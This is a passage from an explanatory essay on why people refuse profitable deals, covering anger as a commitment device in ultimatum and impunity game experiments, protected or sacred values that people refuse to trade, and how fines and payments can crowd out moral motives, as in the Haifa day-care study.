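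Proposers might instead know how common such tempers are without knowing who has one. If a share *q* of responders would refuse less than $3, a proposer earns 9(1 − *q*) on average by offering $1, and 7 by offering $3. He should offer $3 to everyone once *q* exceeds 2/9, or about 22 per cent. But then placid responders get $3 too, and they do better than angry ones whenever someone makes a low offer by mistake. Natural selection would then not favour anger, so Frank's theory works only if people can recognise anger in individuals.

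The temper must also be hard to fake, or even-tempered people would pretend to be angry and collect the $3. And it must last, because anger no longer protects a responder if the proposer can wait until she calms down.

### Why people refuse money

Real players behave more like the angry responder than the placid one. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average. Responders refused 16 per cent of offers, and refused less often when the sum or their share of it was larger. Proposers may be generous because they are fair-minded or, as *Social preferences across different populations* points out, because they fear refusal. Fear probably accounts for some of the generosity, since proposers offer less in the dictator game, where the responder cannot refuse.

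These results show that people carry out costly threats, but not that anger makes them do it. Sanfey and four colleagues looked for signs of emotion by scanning the brains of 19 responders while they considered ways of splitting $10 (*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, 2003). Responders accepted every offer of $5 but often refused $1 or $2. The anterior insula, a region involved in anger and disgust, was more active when people made low offers than when they made fair ones or when a computer made the same low offers. It was also more active for offers of $1 than for offers of $2, and responders with more activity there refused more low offers.

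This fits the idea that anger leads to refusal, but the anterior insula is also active when people are in pain, hungry or thirsty, so we cannot identify the emotion from its activity alone. The correlations between insula activity and refusal were moderate, at 0.45 on the right side of the brain and 0.39 on the left, and came from only 19 people.

Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, tested the role of emotion by giving people another way to express it. They had 62 pairs of students play a standard ultimatum game for $20, and another 86 pairs play a version in which the responder could send the proposer a written message along with her decision. Responders refused 12 of 20 offers of $4 or less when they couldn't send messages, but only 6 of 19 when they could. Most of those who could respond to these low offers with a message wrote something angry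 or disapproving, including one who accepted $4 and wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!"

This is better evidence that refusal expresses anger, although the groups facing low offers were small and the message may have served as a cheaper punishment. It also exposes a weakness in anger as a commitment device, because a proposer has less to fear from an angry responder if writing a rude note can replace refusing the money. Waiting seems to have a similar effect. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found in 2011 that responders accepted far more low offers after a delay of about ten minutes. However, the proposers in Xiao and Houser's experiment made much the same offers as proposers in the standard game, even though they knew that responders could send messages.

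### When refusing punishes nobody

In a variant called the impunity game, the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses hers. Refusing then costs her money without hurting him, so it can't punish him or make the outcome more equal. If people still refuse, emotion is a likely explanation.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) that 30 to 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ultimatum game. A similar share refused even when the proposer would never find out. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, a brain-scanning study with 15 participants, responders refused about 45 per cent of unfair offers.

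Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found far fewer refusals in the impunity game. In their experiment, 156 students played both the ultimatum game and the impunity game, and proposers chose between an even split and keeping 80 per cent. Only the responders knew which game they were playing, so proposers could not make lower offers when they were safe from punishment. Responders refused 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game, even though they reported more anger in the impunity game. Among the responders who wore facial sensors, frowning at an offer did not predict refusing it.

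Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse unfair offers because of their preferences about how others behave and what others receive, not because anger overrides those preferences. But the low refusal rate in the impunity game is only weak evidence against Frank's theory. Anger usually makes people want to hurt whoever provoked them, and refusing the money in that game hurts only the responder. To deter proposers, her anger only has to make her refuse when refusing would hurt them. The frowning result is harder to reconcile with the theory, although it rests on only about 20 unfair offers per responder. The experiments also do not explain why refusal rates in the impunity game range from 6.5 to 45 per cent.

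### Recognising anger and honesty

Even if anger causes refusals, proposers must be able to predict it. In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) tested this by photographing and filming 131 responders before telling them about the game. Proposers then offered either €5 or €2 out of €9. All the responders who were offered €5 accepted, but 20 of the 69 who were offered €2 refused. The researchers later showed 304 observers in another city pairs of photographs or silent videos, one of someone who had refused €2 and one of someone who had accepted it, and asked which person had refused.

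Observers who saw photographs chose correctly almost 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected from guessing. With videos they were right 51.7 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. They did best, at about 60 per cent, with the people whose faces had shown the most anger at the low offer.

An accuracy of 55 per cent would help a proposer very little. Suppose he knows that 29 per cent of responders refuse €2, as in this experiment, and can judge single faces with the same accuracy. He should raise his estimate of the chance of refusal to about 33 per cent if a responder looks likely to refuse, and lower it to about 25 per cent if she doesn't. These small changes would seldom affect his offer. But judging a stranger from a photograph with a neutral expression is a hard test, and people usually know more about those they bargain with.

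The evidence on promises is similar. Van Leeuwen and colleagues list more than a dozen studies of whether people can recognise those who will cooperate or repay trust, including one by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Observers typically did only modestly better than chance. *Emotional Expressivity as a Signal of Cooperation* found that people who had made fair offers as proposers showed more emotion of all kinds when they received unfair offers themselves. Observers might use this as a clue, since an expressive face may be a better sign of a cooperative person than a cheerful one.

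In an experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, pairs of strangers talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. But their partners were not reliably more likely to cooperate. The partners may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. Either way, those who smiled more did not get the benefit that Frank's theory requires.

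### The problem of imitators

If an angry face brings higher offers, people who would never refuse money have a reason to fake one. Proposers should then learn to ignore angry faces, and the angry people who refuse low offers would lose money without getting higher offers in return. The same applies to guilt, since swindlers will learn to imitate a blush or an honest smile if it attracts loans.

Reed and DeScioli designed an experiment to test whether anger makes threats credible, but it also shows how well imitated anger can work. In an ultimatum game over one dollar, proposers saw a responder's demand and a short video of her face before making an offer. The responder was an actress who looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70 per cent of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded 50 per cent, her expression made no difference, presumably because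 proposers already believed she would refuse anything lower. Proposers therefore treated anger as evidence that she meant a threat they would otherwise have doubted. But as van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, the actress never had to decide whether to refuse an offer, so the experiment doesn't show that an angry face is an honest signal.

Words are even easier to fake than facial expressions, but they often influence people too. According to Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), strangers who have already broken someone's trust often win it back with promises and apologies. *Credible Threats* (2025) offers a theory in which spoken threats affect behaviour through beliefs and emotions, even where standard models predict no effect.

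Frank replied that imitation is difficult, because people have little control over blushing or over some of the facial muscles that express emotion. He accepted that some people would imitate successfully, but argued that they could not take over completely. The ditch-clearing game helps to show why. Each farmer gets 3 if both clear and 1 if both skip. If only one clears, that farmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. Suppose honest farmers always clear, cheats always skip, and an honest farmer can give up 0.6 of his payoff to check possible partners carefully enough to find another honest one.

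An honest farmer who checks gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. One who takes a partner at random gets 3*h* on average, where *h* is the share of honest farmers. If *h* is above 0.8, honest farmers do better without checking. Cheats then do better than honest farmers and become more common. If *h* falls below 0.8, honest farmers start to check and work only with each other, so the cheats get 1 each and honesty spreads again. The population should settle at around 80 per cent honest.

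This answers the claim that imitation must destroy the signal, provided that careful checking can distinguish honest people from cheats. The experiments with photographs give little support for that assumption. People who have known each other for a long time might judge each other better, but they can also rely on reputation, which gives even a selfish person a reason to keep her word.

### Whether it is self-interest after all

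The reason people evolved a motive can differ from what they want when they act on it, so an angry responder need not be self-interested even if a quick temper earns money on average. Reed and DeScioli point out that disgust protected people from infection before anyone knew about microorganisms. People who recoiled from rotten meat then were not trying to avoid bacteria. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, makes the same point about a mother who wishes she could take her child's place in surgery. Her wish may exist because it helped her ancestors' genes to spread, but she wants her child to be spared.

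The angry responder likewise wants to punish the proposer, not to attract better offers. If better offers were her only aim, her anger would not work as a commitment device. Refusing a low offer can't improve it in a game she will play only once, so she would accept. A disposition that benefits people on average can still be disastrous in a particular case. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank began his book with the Hatfields' massacre of some of the McCoys, an act of revenge that only led to more revenge against the Hatfields.

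Frank's theory therefore contradicts the narrow version of rational choice as a description of people's aims, but it uses self-interest to explain why they have other aims. It doesn't establish whether the stallholder repays her friend because she cares about him, because she thinks cheating is wrong, or because she dreads feeling guilty, and her friend doesn't need to know as long as she repays him.

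The philosophers Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel raise a deeper objection in *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), arguing that Frank's theory depends on what David Gauthier called constrained maximisation. On this view, if you benefit from being the sort of person who cooperates with other cooperators, it is rational to cooperate even when you would gain more by cheating. Critics reply that having a good reason to become trustworthy doesn't give you a reason to repay the loan once you have the money.

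Frank could avoid this objection by treating guilt as part of what the stallholder cares about. If cheating her friend would trouble her more than losing £150, repaying him best satisfies her own preferences, and she needs no special principle telling her to act against them. But then a defender of the wide version of rational choice can accept the whole theory, because guilt is one more thing that affects the stallholder's welfare.

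## Values people refuse to trade

A defender of rational choice can treat the stallholder's guilt as a loss that enough money would outweigh. But people often say there are some things they would not trade for any sum. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called values protected when people refuse to trade them for others, especially for money. Other researchers call them sacred values, whether or not they are religious. Lim and Baron give the example of a person who is asked how many animal species we should allow to die out each year and answers none, under any circumstances.

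### Why no price exists

Suppose a company offers to buy a farmer's field, which her family has worked for generations. If keeping the field is worth 200,000 units of utility to her, and each pound is worth one unit, she will sell for anything above £200,000. Her price is £200,000, the amount at which she is indifferent between selling the field and keeping it.

Now suppose she gives the field strict priority, so that money only breaks ties. She then ranks keeping the field with no payment above losing it for any sum, so there is no price at which she would be indifferent. Giving the field a very large value would not have the same effect, because if it were worth £1 billion to her, she would sell it for a pound more. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes the rate at which money can substitute for a protected good as infinite.

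Strict priority also conflicts with the continuity axiom, which requires a break-even risk for every loss. Consider three outcomes, from best to worst: she keeps the field and gains £10,000, she keeps it and gains nothing, or she loses it and gains nothing. With the ordinary utilities above, these are worth 210,000, 200,000 and 0. A gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle outcome when the risk *r* of losing the field satisfies

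(1 − *r*) × 210,000 = 200,000

which gives a risk of about 4.8 per cent. But if she gives strict priority to her chance of keeping the field, any risk above zero makes the gamble worse than the middle outcome, and a risk of exactly zero makes it better. There is no risk at which she is indifferent.

Giving the field infinite value would not represent her ranking either. She obviously prefers a 90 per cent chance of keeping it to a 10 per cent chance, but both would have infinite expected utility and so would rank equally.

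### When the question itself offends

Fiske and Tetlock (1997) observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked what their children or friendships are worth in money find the question offensive as well as difficult. They define a taboo trade-off as a comparison or transaction that violates deeply held beliefs about how people should conduct certain relationships. They write that "to compare is to destroy", because someone who works out the cash value of a friendship shows that he is not much of a friend, whatever figure he reaches.

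Values that people refuse to trade are hard to fit into a model in which people score every option before choosing. The model assumes that scoring an option leaves its value unchanged, but scoring these values is itself a kind of disloyalty to them.

Fiske's theory of relationships helps explain which comparisons offend. He distinguishes four ways people organise their relationships: they share things, defer to rank, keep things even, or trade at a price. People make trade-offs fairly easily within one of these arrangements, but not between them. They object most when someone brings prices into a relationship based on sharing. A dinner guest who offers to pay for his meal may insult his host, while a restaurant owner who waives the bill seems generous. Societies differ in which arrangement they apply to which dealings, so a trade that is taboo in one society may be ordinary in another.

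Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe experiments from 2000 in which Tetlock and others showed people proposals to trade sacred values for money. The participants responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", which means acting to reaffirm the value.

People react differently when two sacred values conflict. Psychologists call this a tragic trade-off. A hospital director who refuses a child an operation to save $1 million makes a taboo trade-off. If she has one donor liver and two dying children, her choice is tragic, and most people would pity her. In one experiment that supports this distinction, Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being the American president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When both programmes involved protected values, participants said in 66 per cent of cases that neither cut would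 be immoral, so people can compare protected values with each other. However, in 23 per cent of these cases they also said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 per cent when neither value was protected.

Officials cannot always avoid taboo trade-offs. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials conceal these trade-offs by using vague language, passing the decision to someone else or putting it off. If a transport minister declines to spend £5 million on a barrier that would save one life, an economist can infer that she won't pay that much to save a life, even if she insists that lives have no price.

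### Offering money for sacred land

Someone who refuses a payment may want a larger one. It would be stronger evidence against ordinary cost-benefit reasoning if people objected more to a deal when someone added money to it. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) looked for this reaction among 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

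All the participants opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about, but only some rejected it no matter how much it might benefit their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists. By this definition, 46 per cent of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and 54 per cent of the students were absolutists about Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return. About 80 per cent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

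Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. In one experiment the settlers considered these:

- **The basic deal:** Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and absorb no refugees, and there would be two states.
- **The deal with money:** the United States would also give Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **The deal with a symbolic concession:** the Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

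Israel would absorb no refugees under any of these deals, so the symbolic concession was meant to add no practical value. In other experiments, the deals offered Palestinian families $1,000 a year for ten years, or promised a life free of violence instead.

When the deal included a material benefit, participants who were not absolutists objected less, as an economist would expect, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' reaction. The odds that a Palestinian student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that a settler would express intense support for violence fell by about three quarters. The concessions didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, which makes a practical explanation for the softer reaction less likely.

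An economist might suggest that the payment conveyed bad news, for instance that the other side thought the absolutists' loyalty was for sale. This can't fully explain their reaction, because the other participants received the same offers and reacted in the opposite way. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to be absolutists, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they distrusted their opponents. The deals were also imaginary, and people might respond differently to real ones.

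In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports that he, Ginges and Douglas Medin found similar effects among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. One issue was Iran's right to nuclear capability, which initially had no religious significance. These results extend the finding to other conflicts, but they come from the same team, and replication by independent researchers would be more convincing.

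The minimal version of rational choice can describe an absolutist as someone who prefers a deal without money to the same deal with money. But a negotiator who assumed that adding money could never make a deal worse would have made these people angrier.

### The problem of tiny risks

The main rational-choice objection is that nobody acts as if a value were absolute. If the farmer gives her field priority over everything else, she must always prefer a smaller chance of losing it to a larger one, whatever she has to give up. Driving to a friend's wedding slightly raises her chance of causing an accident and having to sell the field to pay the damages, so she should stay at home. She should also give up holidays and restaurant meals and spend the money on lawyers and insurance, as long as another pound reduces the risk at all. She does none of this, so on this argument she must put some limit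 on the field's value.

Baron and Leshner point out that repetition strengthens the argument. If officials accept a 10 per cent chance of losing a species each time they make a certain kind of decision, they will lose about one species for every ten decisions. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify losing a species therefore shouldn't accept the policy, even though each decision involves only a risk.

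People do not always live up to their values, so the farmer's behaviour alone doesn't prove that her value has a limit. Baron and Leshner therefore tested what people endorsed after further thought. They first asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children. On average, the students called 57 per cent unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked for a benefit that would justify an action they had ruled out, they could think of one in about half the cases, but they withdrew only about 10 per cent of their refusals.

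In a later experiment, 49 people imagined being officials who had to decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the possible benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if a participant said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then. When the benefit was certain, participants approved the wheat in these percentages of cases:

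| Chance of harm | Value not protected | Value protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86 | 43 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72 | 28 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 34 | 8 |

People who had apparently ruled out any harm often accepted a very small chance of it. They might have treated a chance of one in ten million as zero, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied the number of harmful events, from 1 to 125. Participants with protected values were less willing to accept 125 events than one, although someone with an absolute value should refuse even one. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This fits many of their participants, but in the wheat experiment people with protected values still refused more than half the time when the chance of harm was one in ten million.

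### How the question changes the answer

In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin found that people with protected values can seem either indifferent to consequences or unusually attentive to them. They gave 74 students three dilemmas. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam for a month each year would save them but wipe out two species downstream.

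Half the students answered questions in a format that Ilana Ritov and Baron had used. They said whether they would open the dam, then gave the largest number of extinctions downstream at which they would still open it. As in the earlier research, students with protected values gave lower numbers than the others. Some people in such studies won't cause even one extinction to prevent 20.

The other students answered a series of yes-or-no questions about whether they would open the dam if it killed 2 species, 6 species, and so on up to 18. In this group, students with protected values accepted more extinctions downstream than those without, which brought them closer to minimising the total loss.

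Bartels and Medin suggest that the first form draws attention to whether one should cause harm at all, while the series of questions implies that some trade is appropriate and draws attention to the net benefit. They compare this to selling a family heirloom. An owner may be reluctant to sell it at any price, but if she decides to sell, her respect for it may make her insist on the best price she can get. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it directly. Baron pointed out that some of the most extreme answers might show only a preference for acting or not acting, rather than attention to numbers.

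The result makes it risky to conclude from one kind of question that people are generally indifferent to consequences. In a 2004 paper also called *Protected Values*, Carmen Tanner and Medin even found that people with strong protected values were less affected than others by how the researchers framed a choice. How consistent such people are compared with others seems to depend on what the researcher varies.

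### A rule is not an infinite weight

Someone who refuses to trade may be following a rule about her own acts, like the woman who won't tell one lie to prevent five. The argument from tiny risks assumes instead that a protected value is an enormous weight on an outcome. If the farmer's rule is never to sell the field, she doesn't have to minimise every chance of losing it, so she can drive to the wedding.

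Baron and Leshner accept that protected values often work this way. They describe earlier research in which people who wanted to protect forests said they should not buy shares in a company that destroyed forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest. These people also tended to say that destroying a small forest was as bad as destroying a large one. Both answers make sense as a refusal to take part in destruction, though they are strange if the aim is to save as many trees as possible.

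The reply works less well for duties to act, and Tanner and Medin found that people associated protected values with such duties more often than with prohibitions. Compared with a rule against causing extinctions, a duty to prevent them is much more like a goal, and someone who gave that duty absolute priority would again have to spend everything she had on reducing tiny risks.

A person who follows a prohibition must also decide which risks count as breaking it. Suppose an official refuses to approve any product with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If she approves 10,000 products at this limit, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. She therefore needs a rule for the series of approvals as well as for each one.

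A limit on the risk of harm would not by itself explain the results of the wheat experiment either. When the chance of harm was one in ten million, 43 per cent of people with protected values approved if the benefit was certain, but only 13 per cent did if the benefit had a one-in-ten chance. Perhaps they refused above some level of risk and weighed the harm against the benefit below it. That would be coherent, but less absolute than what many of them said.

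Some people may also refuse because they don't trust their own judgement. Most political terrorists have believed they were serving a greater good, so a person might sensibly resolve never to commit terrorism, even if it one day seems justified to her. Baron and Leshner offered participants a similar reason, that the benefits might be great enough but people can't recognise such cases. Participants chose it only 9 per cent of the time. *Accounting for Some of the Flexiblity of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2007) notes that people may also disbelieve the scenario and think the fish will survive even if nobody opens the dam.

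### Whether refusal is a feeling or a rule

The outrage in these studies raises the possibility that people refuse because of an immediate emotion and justify the refusal with a rule afterwards. The psychologist Joshua Greene's research on moral dilemmas gives this idea some support. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) describes two of the dilemmas Greene used. Most people approve of flipping a switch to divert a runaway rail car so that it kills one worker instead of five. But most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the car, although this would also kill one person and save five.

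In 2001 Greene and his colleagues reported that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" harms such as pushing the man. In a 2004 study, people who approved of a personal harm that saved more lives took longer to answer and had more activity in brain areas associated with deliberate thought. Greene proposed a dual-process theory in which an emotional reaction against the harm comes first and people need deliberate reasoning to override it.

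The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that emotion alone can't explain moral disapproval. Circumcising a baby is a personal harm by Greene's criteria, yet many people in societies with no rule against it consider it acceptable. Nichols thinks people disapprove when an act breaks a rule they hold, and more strongly when the act also upsets them. Bartels's experiments fit this account. People who endorsed a rule against causing a certain harm were less willing to approve of causing it when they considered that option alone. When they could compare it with allowing a greater harm, they judged both options by the total harm.

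In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of rules in the brain. They had 43 adults choose between pairs of statements about themselves, from liking Coke or Pepsi to believing or not believing in God. The participants could then sell their answers by signing a document that stated the opposite. They either named a minimum price between $1 and $100 or refused to sell, and a roll of dice determined the offer. If the offer exceeded their price, they received the full offer, so they had no reason to ask for more than the lowest amount they would accept.

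On average, participants put 59 per cent of their answers up for sale. Thirty-two of them had been in a brain scanner when they first read the statements. Statements whose answers they later refused to sell had produced more activity in a brain region associated with judging right and wrong and in another associated with retrieving rules. Those whose answers they were willing to sell had produced more activity in regions associated with costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules rather than as utilities.

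That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. These brain regions have more than one function, and the region near the front of the brain that the researchers had linked to costs and benefits was no more active for the values people sold than for those they kept. Some participants may also have refused to sell only because $100 was too little. There was also evidence of emotion. The opposites of the values people refused to sell produced more activity in the amygdala, a region associated with emotional arousal. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, participants also reported much more anger about sacred values than about other values.

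Berns and colleagues surveyed their participants again 6 to 14 months later, and the results are the best evidence that a passing emotion does not explain these refusals. Participants gave the same answers for 96 per cent of their sacred values. They said they had chosen on grounds of right and wrong 73 per cent of the time for sacred values, compared with 28 per cent for values they had been willing to sell. Anger at a low offer in the ultimatum game can fade within minutes, so a refusal that lasts for months is more likely to come from a settled rule, even if a person feels angry when asked to break it.

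### Asking people to price nature

Governments that use cost-benefit analysis sometimes survey people about how much money a forest or species is worth to them. Some respondents refuse to name a sum or say that no sum would be enough. Researchers call these protest responses and often treat them as a flaw in the survey. They try to avoid them by asking whether the person would accept a specific amount. Elizabeth Anderson argues that the method itself is flawed because it doesn't allow people to value a species as a higher good that they should not exchange for lower ones.

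Suppose nine residents would each accept £100 for the loss of a local wood, and a tenth says that no amount would be enough. If a researcher takes her answer literally, the average is infinite and her answer alone decides the result. If he leaves her out, the average is £100, as though she cared no more than her neighbours. Developers who average raters' judgements of an AI system face a similar choice when one rater rejects an output outright. Asking residents what they would pay to save the wood avoids infinite answers, since nobody can pay more than they have, but it makes the result depend on their wealth.

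Even people who name a sum may not be valuing the quantity they were asked about. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) argues that they often judge how important a good is in general and ignore how much of it the survey describes. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. If people would pay £30 to save 2,000 birds and £33 to save 200,000, for example, the implied value of a bird falls from 1.5p to less than 0.02p. A government could justify or reject the same programme depending on which figure it used.

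It is reasonable to value additional birds somewhat less, because saving the first thousand of a species may matter more than saving the next thousand. But we would also expect someone who thinks killing birds is wrong, and pays to support that principle, to give nearly the same amount whatever the number. The people who gave no more to save four pandas than to save one may instead have been responding to a feeling about pandas. A survey that records only the payment can't distinguish these explanations.

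Baron and Leshner suggest measuring protected values by asking about small risks and scaling up. If a resident would accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of losing the wood for £5, multiplying by 10,000 values the wood at £50,000. They leave open whether people would accept such a calculation. A resident who had never thought about small risks might agree that £50,000 was about right, but one who follows a rule against selling the wood could take the £5 and refuse the £50,000 without contradicting herself.

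## When payments and fines weaken moral motives

Most moral motives are less absolute than protected values. A parent who picks up her child from day care on time out of consideration for the teacher will still be late if being on time requires too great a sacrifice. It seems natural to expect a fine for lateness to add to her consideration and give her more reason to be on time.

That reasoning assumes that motives are additive, so a payment or fine adds to a person's existing motives without changing them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption and note that economists usually make it without stating it. The assumption fails when an incentive weakens a moral or social motive, which is called crowding out, or strengthens one, which is called crowding in.

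### Small fines and large ones

Suppose a parent's consideration for the teacher gives the parent a motive of strength 5 to be on time. A fine of any size reduces this motive by 3 and adds a motive equal to the fine. With a fine of *f*, the parent's total motive is 5 − 3 + *f*.

| Fine | Motive if the fine simply adds | Motive with crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 |

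The fine of 2 backfires because it removes more motivation than it adds. The fine of 4 works, but it raises her motivation by only 1. A manager who saw punctuality improve under the larger fine might think the parents were as considerate as before, even though they had lost most of their consideration.

In this example, the mere presence of a fine weakens the moral motive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this categorical crowding out, and distinguish it from marginal crowding out, which grows with the size of the incentive. In their model, the loss also depends on how strong the moral motive was at first. A parent who never cared about the teacher has no moral motive to lose, so a fine of 2 raises her total motive from 0 to 2. The same fine can therefore make careless parents more punctual and considerate ones less so, and the overall result depends on how many there are of each.

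An experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reanalyse, shows how a successful incentive can hide crowding out. In the experiment, 192 German students decided how much to contribute to a common project. Without a bonus, they contributed 37 units on average, while someone who cared only about her own earnings would have contributed 25. A small bonus for the highest contributor made no significant difference. A large one raised the average to 53, but a purely selfish participant would have contributed 50 with that bonus. The amount that self-interest could not explain therefore fell from 12 units to 3, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

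### Late parents in Haifa

The most famous evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed for 20 weeks in *A Fine is a Price*. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents were late a teacher had to wait with the child. The contract mentioned no penalty. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They cancelled it at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four centres never charged a fine.

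These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Six centres is a small sample, but lateness rose in all of them. The fine was also small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a baby-sitter in Israel earned, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

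Later attempts to find the same effect have failed, though neither of the two below closely replicated the original study. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the situation to people online and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not shift in the way Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. But people may not know how they would react to a real fine. Parents in Haifa took a few weeks to settle into being late, while people answering a survey have no time to get used to paying.

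Parents became more punctual after Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began fining them for late pick-ups in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The earlier figure is an estimate from 11 of the town's 32 centres, because the others had kept incomplete records or thrown them away. In those 11 centres, the January-to-May total fell from 271 to 157, although it rose in three. The study had no comparison group.

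The French fine differed from the Israeli one in almost every respect. It rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, from €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour. Two parents on the minimum wage would pay €12 for an hour's delay, more than either of them earned in an hour. The town spent a year designing the scheme with parents and staff, explained that lateness disrupted the staff's own family lives, and reserved the right to exclude children whose parents kept coming late. Deschamps and Pénin attribute the scheme's success to all of these features. That success shows that a fine need not backfire, but because the town introduced the features together, we can't tell which of them prevented it.

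### Blood and nuclear waste

Economists were arguing about crowding out long before the day-care study. In 1970 Richard Titmuss claimed that payment undermines people's sense of civic duty, and that paying blood donors makes them less willing to give. The leading economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow discussed the claim. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee 1997) reports that both assumed the effects of payment add to those of altruism, so a higher price should increase the supply of blood. Their assumption was partly understandable, since Titmuss offered little hard evidence.

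Studies of students soon gave Titmuss partial support. Deschamps and Pénin describe work by Ireland and Koch, published in 1973, in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood on offer and larger ones raised it again, as in the small model. Field trials have given him less support, and some found that rewards raise donation. Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer tested rewards in a trial with more than 10,000 previous donors in Switzerland. A lottery ticket increased donations, mainly among the less motivated donors, while a free cholesterol test made no clear difference. The lottery result fits the idea that a reward has little civic motive to weaken in such donors, though a lottery ticket may also feel less like a wage than cash does.

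Frey and Oberholzer-Gee looked for crowding out in a different civic duty by asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes, with and without compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the offer of money reduced acceptance from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in another of 206.

The size of the offer made no difference. The small model predicts that once a payment has weakened people's moral motive, a larger one should win some of them back. Perhaps even the largest offer was too small to matter, or perhaps residents regarded any payment as a bribe, much as some of the Israeli settlers did when money was added to a peace deal. The residents were also answering a survey, so they gave up no real money by refusing.

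### What people learn from a fine

Gneezy and Rustichini offer an explanation of the day-care result in which every parent is rational and selfish. Before the fine, parents did not know what the owner would do if they were late too often, and she might even have refused to keep the child. When she announced a fine of 10 shekels, they concluded that this cheap penalty was the worst she would do. They still believed this after she cancelled the fine, so they went on being late.

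Their other explanation gave the paper its title. Parents had seen the teacher who waited as someone doing them a favour, and they thought it wrong to take advantage of her. Once there was a fine, they saw the extra time as a service with a price, and there is nothing wrong with buying as much of a service as one wants. Thomas Schelling's memory of working at the White House in the early 1950s may be a case of the same thing. Staff willingly met on Saturdays until the president ordered overtime pay for them, after which Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. (It is also possible that the people who called the meetings stopped once they cost money.)

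On this second explanation alone, parents should have gone back to treating the teacher's time as a favour when the fine was removed. To explain the last four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is unattractive, and that their data cannot refute either explanation.

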